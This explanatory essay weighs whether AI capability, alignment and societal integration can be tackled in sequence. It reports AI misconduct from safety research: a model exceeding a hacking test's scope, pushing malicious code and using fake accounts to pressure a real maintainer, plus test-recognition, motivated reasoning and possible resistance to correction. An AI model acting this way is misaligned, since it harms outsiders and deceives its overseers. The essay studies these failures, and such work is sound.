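# Whether AI capability, alignment and societal integration problems can be solved one after another

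## The three problems and the orders in which they could be solved

People planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face three large problems: building systems that can do more, making those systems act as people intend, and fitting them into law, work and politics. Many plans take a sequential approach, in which people finish all or most of one problem before they start seriously on the next. The parallel approach is to work on two or more at once, before anyone knows how any of them will turn out. Which approach makes sense depends on what the problems are, what would count as solving them, and how long each can wait.

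### Capability, alignment and integration

The capability problem is how to build AI systems that can do more, up to and beyond human level. One example of progress is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, which he found together with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The hypothesis, which concerns how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate, had gone unproved since 1859. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics,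 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checking programs had accepted it.

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than their overseers. A very capable system can still fail to do what people intend. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to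 a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Ignorance of what people wanted does not explain the model's behaviour, and a model that merely knew more might well do the same. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation to test whether the model had misread the situation. On long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits the model, when asked directly, usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even with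 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section with the words DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some of them the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

Societal integration is the adjustment of laws, institutions, work, security and power-sharing to capable AI. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, White describes a 2026 case in which the US government ordered Anthropic to bar everyone who was not a US national, including its own staff, from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. The problem was entirely about who was allowed to use the models and how a company could carry out such an order at short notice, since the models' capabilities and how well they followed instructions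 had not changed that day.

Some forms of integration are less visible. Days after the Riemann proof passed its checks, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete explanation that humans could follow and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem. The proof had been machine-checked before mathematicians had settled what to do with such results.

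Much of this adjustment happens without anyone directing it, as workers change jobs and firms reorganise. Governance work is the deliberate part, done through rules, agreements, oversight bodies and public capacity (the staff and expertise a government needs to act). Governance work continues after a system is aligned. A post on the forum LessWrong, *alignment is not all you need*, gives the example of a government that controls an aligned and very powerful AI but still has to weigh opposing interests, keep control of the system and win some public consent for its plans. Integration also shapes development, rather than only following it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions shape AI development, AI changes the economy and society, and institutions adapt and then shape the next round of AI.

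### What "solved" can mean

A plan to solve one problem before the next needs some way to tell when the first is solved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers an unusually careful test for alignment in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* The test concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and combines two goals.

One goal is safety, in the narrow sense of avoiding a loss of control. By loss of control, Carlsmith means that AI systems seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The other goal is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. People who could use the technology to cure cancer but choose not to would still meet this goal. For Carlsmith, the core of the problem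 is that pursuing the benefits can lead to the loss of control.

Solving alignment in this sense means achieving both goals by building superintelligent AI agents and becoming able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely. People can fall short of this without failing. They *avoid* the problem if they never build such agents. They *handle* it if they build the agents and keep control of them, but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematical research. In either case, people might still get the main benefits another way, such as from AI with a narrower range of skills. It may therefore be unnecessary to solve alignment fully before moving on to the next problem in a sequence.

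In other respects the definition is weaker than the word "solved" suggests. A solution provides safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next, but it doesn't have to ensure that people can keep control of still more powerful systems, that safe methods can keep pace with a reckless competitor, or that safety lasts. Carlsmith accepts that one developer could solve alignment in this sense when it is already too late, because a rogue system is loose elsewhere or less careful rivals hold most of the power.

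Others doubt that alignment can ever be finished. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that it is a continuing task for three reasons. Human values differ between people and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. Even if those values were settled, no general procedure could certify that a complex system would follow them in every situation. And systems that are each aligned can still cause harm together through competition and feedback. Two other 2026 papers take similar views. *AI Finds A Way* holds that people must keep re-examining which uses of AI are acceptable, because capabilities, attitudes and laws change. *Alignment as Institutional Design* treats alignment as governance that people manage, imperfectly, for as long as a system runs.

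Großmann's and Carlsmith's positions conflict less than they seem to. Großmann's case against certification rests on worst-case results from computer science, and Großmann acknowledges that these do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. The results count against a permanent, all-purpose guarantee, which Carlsmith does not ask for. A sequence can still use a milestone like Carlsmith's as the signal to move on, but work on alignment must continue afterwards because new systems and new uses will reopen the question. Capability and integration have no natural end either, so solving the three problems in order can only sensibly mean doing most of the work on one before moving to the next.

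### The possible orders

Four orders cover most of the positions that people hold:

1. **Capability, then alignment, then integration.** Developers build more capable systems, learn from those systems how to align them, and society adjusts to the outcome.
2. **Alignment before any further capability.** Developers stop at roughly the present level until researchers have solved alignment.
3. **Alignment first, with integration left to aligned AI.** Researchers concentrate on alignment while capability advances, and people then use the aligned systems to deal with society's other problems.
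4. **All three at once.** Work on alignment and on institutions proceeds alongside the building of more capable systems.

People disagree about whether capability or alignment should come first. In the comments on the LessWrong post *a note about differential technological development*, one participant says a common belief among researchers at some organisations is that "we can't do alignment until we have an AGI in front of us". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual work. Another participant replies that the belief comes in degrees, since someone may think only that AI must reach a certain level of capability before researchers can learn anything useful. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a statement Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved.

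Many people who expect superintelligence would leave integration to aligned AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes their view as a choice between two outcomes, in which humanity either fails at alignment and permanently loses power, or succeeds and uses aligned AI to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, as does Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In remarks reported in *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (IANS, 2026), Wang called it "lazy thinking" to treat safety as the only problem left, and objected to handing society over to AI even if the handover went safely.

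A strategy from the research organisation RAND is a good example of working on everything at once. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will run. To do so, the country would spend money now on AI safety research, technology to verify future agreements, regulatory expertise, preparing society for disruption and plans for emergencies. The argument rests more on uncertainty about the future than on any claim that the problems are inseparable.

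Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave one of the clearest statements of a sequence in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the best path "might be something like" solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company ...". By solving alignment, he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He expects society to cope with the second step by learning quickly from its mistakes.

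Altman wants society involved before the engineers have finished. He writes that the safety issues need solving "technically and societally", that users should have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on, and that the sooner the world starts to discuss those bounds and what collective alignment means, the better. This is slightly at odds with the numbered list. If step one requires AI systems to act on what people collectively want, somebody has to find out what that is, or at least agree on how to find out, before step one is complete. That public deliberation is governance work, so Altman's own definition of alignment puts some governance in step one.

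### Timelines and deadlines

A timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a stated level of capability. People who appear to disagree about timing often have different levels in mind. Short timelines were common by late 2026. In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers or AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not.

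Much of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research, causing very rapid progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for one on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let a given amount of it do roughly ten times as much work each year. Together, these trends increase AI's potential research effort about 25-fold annually. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI's share rivals the human one, total effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI's, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The calculation assumes that the trends hold until AI reaches parity with human researchers,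 and fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

Some evidence suggests that the first part of this process has begun. The research organisation METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the gain. A doubling is still far short of a century of progress in a decade. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

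A problem's deadline, as distinct from a timeline, is the point after which a failure to solve it can no longer be put right. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, describes such a point for alignment. It is a late stage at which AI systems act so fast, and with such high stakes, that humans are unlikely to recover from a major error if they have not decisively solved the main safety problems. The deadline for alignment therefore falls near the arrival of very powerful AI, and a later arrival would postpone it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives this as the main reason to favour delay, but notes that delay would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that superintelligent AI could reduce, such as those from synthetic biology.

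Integration may have earlier deadlines than alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some measures, including agreements to share power after AGI and reforms to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins. If they are right, leaving integration until last would mean doing some of this work too late.

The choice between the orders depends on whether each step needs the result of the one before it, and whether there is time to take all the steps in turn before the deadlines pass. Starting a step without a result it needs means guesswork and later rework, but waiting gains nothing if the step doesn't need that result.

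## Capability before alignment: learning from systems that exist

The case for putting capability first is that alignment research needs capable systems to study. If so, people who try to solve alignment in advance are guessing about machines that nobody has built, and they will have to redo much of their work later. How far capability should advance ahead of alignment then depends on what researchers learn from each new system.

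### Why researchers might need the systems first

The argument starts from the way developers train AI models, first on large amounts of text and then on tasks where success earns a reward, rather than writing rules for their behaviour. Nobody can predict everything this training will produce, so theory is a poor guide to how a particular model will fail, but running the model reveals some of its failures. Researchers also need real systems to test fixes. To find out whether a method stops a model from deceiving its overseers, for example, they have to try it on a model that does so.

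That last step is weaker than it looks, because researchers can sometimes create the failure they want to study. Taylor, an author of UK AISI's research on oversight, writes that existing methods can usually find a hidden goal that people have deliberately built into a model, when the model is aware of that goal. Alignment researchers can therefore start studying some failures before they appear unprompted, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

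OpenAI made a version of this argument in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". It wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Gradual release was also meant to give people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low. But OpenAI said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to rise, and that it might change its release plans significantly if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits.

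The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, also from 2023, used similar reasoning against a pause in AI development, which would confine alignment researchers to the models they already had. Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to examine, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. The essay argued that this work achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. Capable language models then made new methods possible, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The essay predicted that a pause would bring back the earlier conditions, and that plausible but false theories would go unchallenged for lack of evidence.

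This history is good evidence that researchers learned how to make models helpful and polite once they had models to practise on. Critics doubt that it shows progress on the hard part of alignment, because a model trained to give preferred answers may only have learned to play a pleasant character. The failure of early theory also does not show that experiments will succeed, since both could fail if alignment is extremely difficult.

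### What the July 2026 test taught

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 is a useful test of the argument because the testers were measuring hacking skill and found an alignment failure by accident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two kinds of simulated network. It found 19 out-of-scope actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

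In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the exercise. When an outside programmer warned that the model's contribution was malicious, the model used a fake account to vouch for the code. When a reviewer found problems, it called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them, and tried to slip the malicious part back in. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce. The testers had also made mistakes. In some of the exercises, their instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution.

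The institute's security team discovered the incident on 28 July when it noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained it within about an hour. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was ready to resume most testing by October, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

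People learn these lessons from existing AI systems only if they look for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, when it came across a set of records that its first search had missed.

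UK AISI replayed the July incident using a simulator with no internet access, which invented the results of the model's actions. These replays then gave researchers information that would have been hard to get from theory. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the developer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason the models gave for believing the developer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the correct year.

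Every invalid reason favoured letting the attack go ahead. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks favours models that reach convenient conclusions. They couldn't confirm this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

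People had warned for years, in general terms, that a system built to complete tasks might do so by harmful means. The replays showed a specific way this happens. A developer that only asked the model whether an attack was wrong could have missed the problem, because the model would often have answered correctly. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning could also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

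### How behaviour changed between models

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 was a special case by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each model had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

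| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
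| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The OpenAI results show that counting a weaker model's attacks can be a poor guide to what stronger models will do. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its reasoning showed that it mostly held back because an attack looked impractical. The next two models were more capable and attacked more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think that growing capability may partly explain this rise and the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's reasoning therefore gave a clue to the later attacks, but someone who only counted attacks would have missed it and might have concluded that the model respected its limits.

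GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when the model ran out of room for more text.

Among the Anthropic models, attacks almost disappeared after Mythos 5. This looks like strong support for learning from real systems, where people study a model's failure and later models no longer show it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI couldn't rule out another explanation, that the newer models had become better at noticing tests of their alignment.

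### When models recognise the test

Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and in the replays of the July incident, a model that suspected a test generally didn't attack. Good behaviour that depends on this suspicion is weak evidence of what the model will do when it thinks nobody is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

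The problem had grown by December 2026. The institute's findings that month, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), included a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's audit looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. On LessWrong, cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company says almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

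According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outside tester Apollo Research concluded that it could not offer reliable evidence of Claude 4.6's alignment, because the model's output so often included suspicions that it was being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that larger models are better at recognising tests, and another that offers a partial remedy: altering a model's internal activity can make it behave more as it would in ordinary use. Test recognition is also hard to measure. Souly and Kirk (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that questions which draw it out well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

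Models also make the opposite mistake. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of a simulation and attacked. Researchers therefore can't assume that models behave either worse or better in a realistic exercise than in the real world. This complicates the capability-first argument, because a more capable system may have more failures worth studying, but researchers' observations of it become harder to trust.

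### Systems that could resist correction

Even trustworthy observations of today's systems may not apply to later ones. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for a May 2026 report. Its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work on today's models because of features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in text that people can read and a limited ability to game tests. Taylor suggests, in a personal comment, that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode today". The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken.

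Developers still rely on lessons from earlier models carrying over to new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think its models are unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Both points are reasonable, but the argument from experience becomes weaker the more a new model differs from earlier ones.

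The gap between current and future systems matters most once a system can resist correction. When people find a failure in a current model, they can shut it down, study it and retrain it. A much more capable system might hide its aims during testing, copy itself beyond its developer's reach or prevent anyone from retraining it. Experiments on systems too weak to do these things can show whether a model tries, but not what it will do once it could succeed. If a fix fails on a system that can resist correction, people may be unable to try another.

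LessWrong readers raised this objection as soon as OpenAI's 2023 statement appeared there. One commenter wrote that access to earlier systems might not make alignment a fairly easy engineering problem, and that an AGI might start improving itself very quickly for reasons nobody could see. Others thought such a jump implausible, and one put its probability at 1% to 5%.

People who favour learning from real systems answer that developers can approach the dangerous point gradually. If each system is only slightly more capable than one people already understand, most of what they know should still apply, and early signs of resistance should appear while the system is too weak to succeed. This is a good answer to the claim that experience with weaker systems is useless. A gradual approach can shrink, but not remove, the final step, at which people first rely on a system that could defeat them.

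Learning from existing systems works only if capability rises smoothly and people have time to study each system before the next one arrives. The second condition already looks doubtful. UK AISI published its analysis of the July incident nearly three months after detecting it, and by then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If METR is right that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, an investigation of the same length now spans roughly twice as much progress.

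### Sutskever's change of emphasis

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, once backed a plan that involved far less learning from released systems. In June 2024 he helped found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose first and only product was to be a safe superintelligence. Its founding announcement called this a "straight-shot" approach. The company would advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and avoid the distraction of selling intermediate products.

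By November 2025 Sutskever's view had shifted. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in staying out of commercial competition, but that the company might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time to arrive and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see its effects. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He added that even a straight shot would involve some gradual release, so the company would still have to choose what to release first.

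Sutskever explained his shift mostly by how people respond to AI. He argued that very powerful AI is hard to imagine, and that seeing it persuades people more than reading essays about it. He expected that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more cautious about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. This supports releasing systems in stages, but for a different reason than the one researchers give. A laboratory can study a capable model privately, whereas the public can only react to something it has seen. Sutskever's shift is therefore better evidence that society needs early experience of AI than that alignment research needs ever more capable models.

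### How large a head start the argument supports

Learning from real systems justifies building some capability before alignment is solved. Järviniemi and colleagues could not have found Mythos 5's particular mix of good answers, bad reasoning and harmful actions by studying GPT-3. But a new system is valuable for this purpose only if it reveals failures that existing ones can't, and researchers still have plenty to learn from existing ones. When the replays left the cause of Mythos 5's behaviour uncertain, the researchers lacked detailed information about its training, which a more capable model would not have supplied.

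The argument therefore supports advancing capability about one modest step at a time. Before each step, developers should have in mind a failure or a fix that they can't study on current models, and have good reason to think they could contain and correct the new system if it failed. The argument doesn't support building a system that could successfully resist correction in order to find out whether it would, because developers can learn from a mistake only if they can still act after making it.

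In 2023 OpenAI set the condition that safety should gain on capability, which offers a rough check on the pace of development. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed on alignment, since the newer Claude models attacked far less but also recognised tests more often. The evidence on oversight is worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The case for developing capability first depends on people seeing how systems fail, so developers have a reason to slow down when those failures become harder to see.

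## Alignment before integration: leaving society's problems to aligned AI

If developers learn enough from existing systems to align much stronger ones, the next step in the sequence would be to hand society's remaining problems to those aligned systems. This deferral means leaving a problem until aligned and more capable AI can help solve it.

### The argument for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, presents the case for leaving society's problems to aligned AI, then answers it. Many of the problems they expect from rapid technological change, such as who may own resources in space, will become pressing only after superintelligence is built. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and human property law will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to write better laws than they could alone. Either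 way, early work on anything except alignment seems to achieve nothing.

This is a good argument about work that AI will soon do far better. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, paying people to search by hand helps only for the short time before that AI arrives and finds far more than they did. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the period of rapid progress, though they would like at least some people to develop expertise in it.

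The drug example also shows that people can defer some tasks within a problem but not others. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill pointed out that even if AI invents thousands of excellent drugs, they will still have to go through human trials and regulatory approval. A health ministry could therefore sensibly spend less on manual searches for drugs and more on capacity for trials in the same year.

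*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* offers another reason to doubt the value of early work. It lists problems that could remain after alignment, including permanent mass unemployment, misuse and the welfare of AI systems. It argues that human researchers won't solve them within a decade, because people have made very little progress on comparable philosophical problems in 300 years. The essay favours pausing AI, but someone who shares its low opinion of human research could just as easily conclude that people should leave the problems to AI.

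A commenter replied that most of the listed problems look soluble, and that some are matters of governance more than research. That distinction greatly affects whether a problem can wait. Sufficiently capable AI may quickly supply an insight that research lacks, but governance requires several parties to agree, and their willingness depends on what they know and how much power they have at the time.

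### Problems that arrive before the help

AI can't help with a problem that has already done its damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people using AI of intermediate capability to seize complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI systems could take power more easily with help from willing humans who already had some power.

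If people seized power before more capable AI arrived, they would own that AI, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance. Alignment would not help, since an aligned system would do what its owners wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that AI may disrupt public reasoning, for instance through mass persuasion, before it is good enough to help people govern such uses.

People can sometimes postpone a problem until AI can help solve it. For example, countries could agree that nobody may send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without wide approval. Society would then have time to use superintelligence to work out how to govern such settlement. But this is possible only if somebody negotiates the agreement early.

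### Opportunities that close early

The best chance to deal with some late-arriving problems comes long before they appear, partly because early rules set precedents. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027. They also think today's rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, could affect how far countries later build up drone armies.

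United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating one, but the talks required consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Governments gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports in its headline that there was "no firm commitment to rein them in".

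This result followed more than ten years of discussion. Anyone who waited for AI to help before starting such talks would probably have to work through many of the same disputes in much less time. Yet those ten years also show that early work can fail to produce a rule. If governments don't agree on one, they will set the precedent through the weapons they build.

Another reason to start early is that institutions and their leaders change slowly. Superintelligence might draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to negotiate and approve it, and new institutions can take years to set up. Political terms usually last years, as do the tenures of many chief executives, and finding a replacement can take months or longer. The people who control superintelligence when it arrives may therefore have been elected or appointed well before then.

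MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies do, partly because of concerns about data privacy and procurement. If so, regulators may be using weaker AI than the companies they regulate, just when the sequential approach relies on them to catch up.

Some people will also lose the power to influence events. AI researchers, for example, can now refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of this influence to disappear once AI can do the research.

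### A bargain made before anyone knows the winner

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would value a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of them.

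The argument depends on additional resources being worth less to a country the more it already has. The first 20% might make it secure and rich, while going from 80% to 100% would add much less. A simple way to represent this is to let the value of a country's resources equal their square root. Suppose there are 100 units in total, the winner of the race takes them all, and the weaker side has a 20% chance of winning. For that side:

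- racing is worth 0.2 × √100 + 0.8 × √0 = 2
- a guaranteed 20 units are worth √20 ≈ 4.5

The weaker side would accept any guaranteed amount above 4 units, because √4 = 2, which is what racing is worth to it. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.8 × √100 = 8 to it. A guaranteed 80 units would be worth about 8.9, and it would accept anything above 64 units, because √64 = 8. Together the two sides need only 68 of the 100 units to be as well off as they would be by racing, which leaves 32 to bargain over.

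If the stronger side wins, keeping everything is worth 10 to it, and honouring the deal is worth 8.9. The promise improved its prospects before the race, but keeping it now would only leave it worse off. The weaker side would have even more reason to break the deal if it won, since sharing would reduce its value from 10 to 4.5. Both sides have the same preferences as before, but the winner no longer needs insurance against losing.

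*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, where MacAskill works, calculates how these gains shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1, and each country values every tenfold increase equally. The table shows the least each side would accept and what would remain for them to divide.

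| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to divide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If the odds are even today and later news moves them to 90% in either side's favour, the units left to divide fall from 9,800 to 6,016. When one side is already ahead, news that favours the other can increase the gains from a deal. But on average the gains shrink over time, because a move towards certainty reduces them by more than an equal move back would restore. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but Forethought argues that the weaker side could offer it a larger share to settle early.

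These calculations assume that both sides agree on the odds. If each side in the square-root example thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64 of the 100 units, and no deal could satisfy both. A government that wanted total control for its own sake would also have little interest in sharing.

Enforcing the deal is even harder, because a winner that could overpower everyone else would have little reason to fear sanctions. Forethought suggests that both countries could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to gain from cheating. They could also build AI systems that enforce the deal even against their own makers. The first idea requires each side to see what the other is building, which may be difficult if decisive technologies are easy to hide. The second relies on mechanisms that would be largely untested at the time when the deal is most attractive.

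The same change in incentives can happen within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power.

### Who gets AI advice, when, and of what kind

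Leaving society's problems to aligned AI assumes that decision-makers will have good AI advice and use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that early choices affect when that advice becomes available, who can get it and what character it has.

Procurement and privacy rules may keep officials from using the best models at a critical moment. Officials could get help from AI sooner if work began now on secure systems, simpler procedures, and collecting data to train AI for particular public tasks. Even a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

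Access matters because superintelligent advice would be a source of power. If only a few company leaders or officials have it, others will find it harder to hold them accountable. Wider access would spread that power, but it could also give more people dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of help to share.

How an AI advises politicians depends on how its developers design it. It could flatter a politician or challenge their views, and it could help them pursue their own interests or refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the president's orders. Its developers have to decide what it should do if an order may be unconstitutional, and how certain it must be before it refuses.

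Designers who solved alignment could make a system reliably follow their decisions, but they would still have to make those decisions. They couldn't leave them entirely to the AI, because its answers would depend partly on how they had already designed and trained it.

### Dangers that remain when alignment succeeds

The case for deferral is more convincing if "aligned" means that AI works out what is right and does it. In the discussion under *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, one commenter distinguishes this from AI that does what people want, and says almost nobody is working on the first kind. Another comment names Sutskever as a possible exception. If AI only does what people want, it matters very much who controls it.

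*alignment is not all you need* describes several problems that would remain, including coordination. Competition could push even a careful developer to release a system before properly applying a known alignment method. A commenter disagrees, arguing that a developer has every reason to apply the method because skipping it would be fatal. This argument is persuasive only if the developer recognises the danger. A developer that thinks a shortcut adds a tiny risk, while a delay would lose the race, might well take the shortcut.

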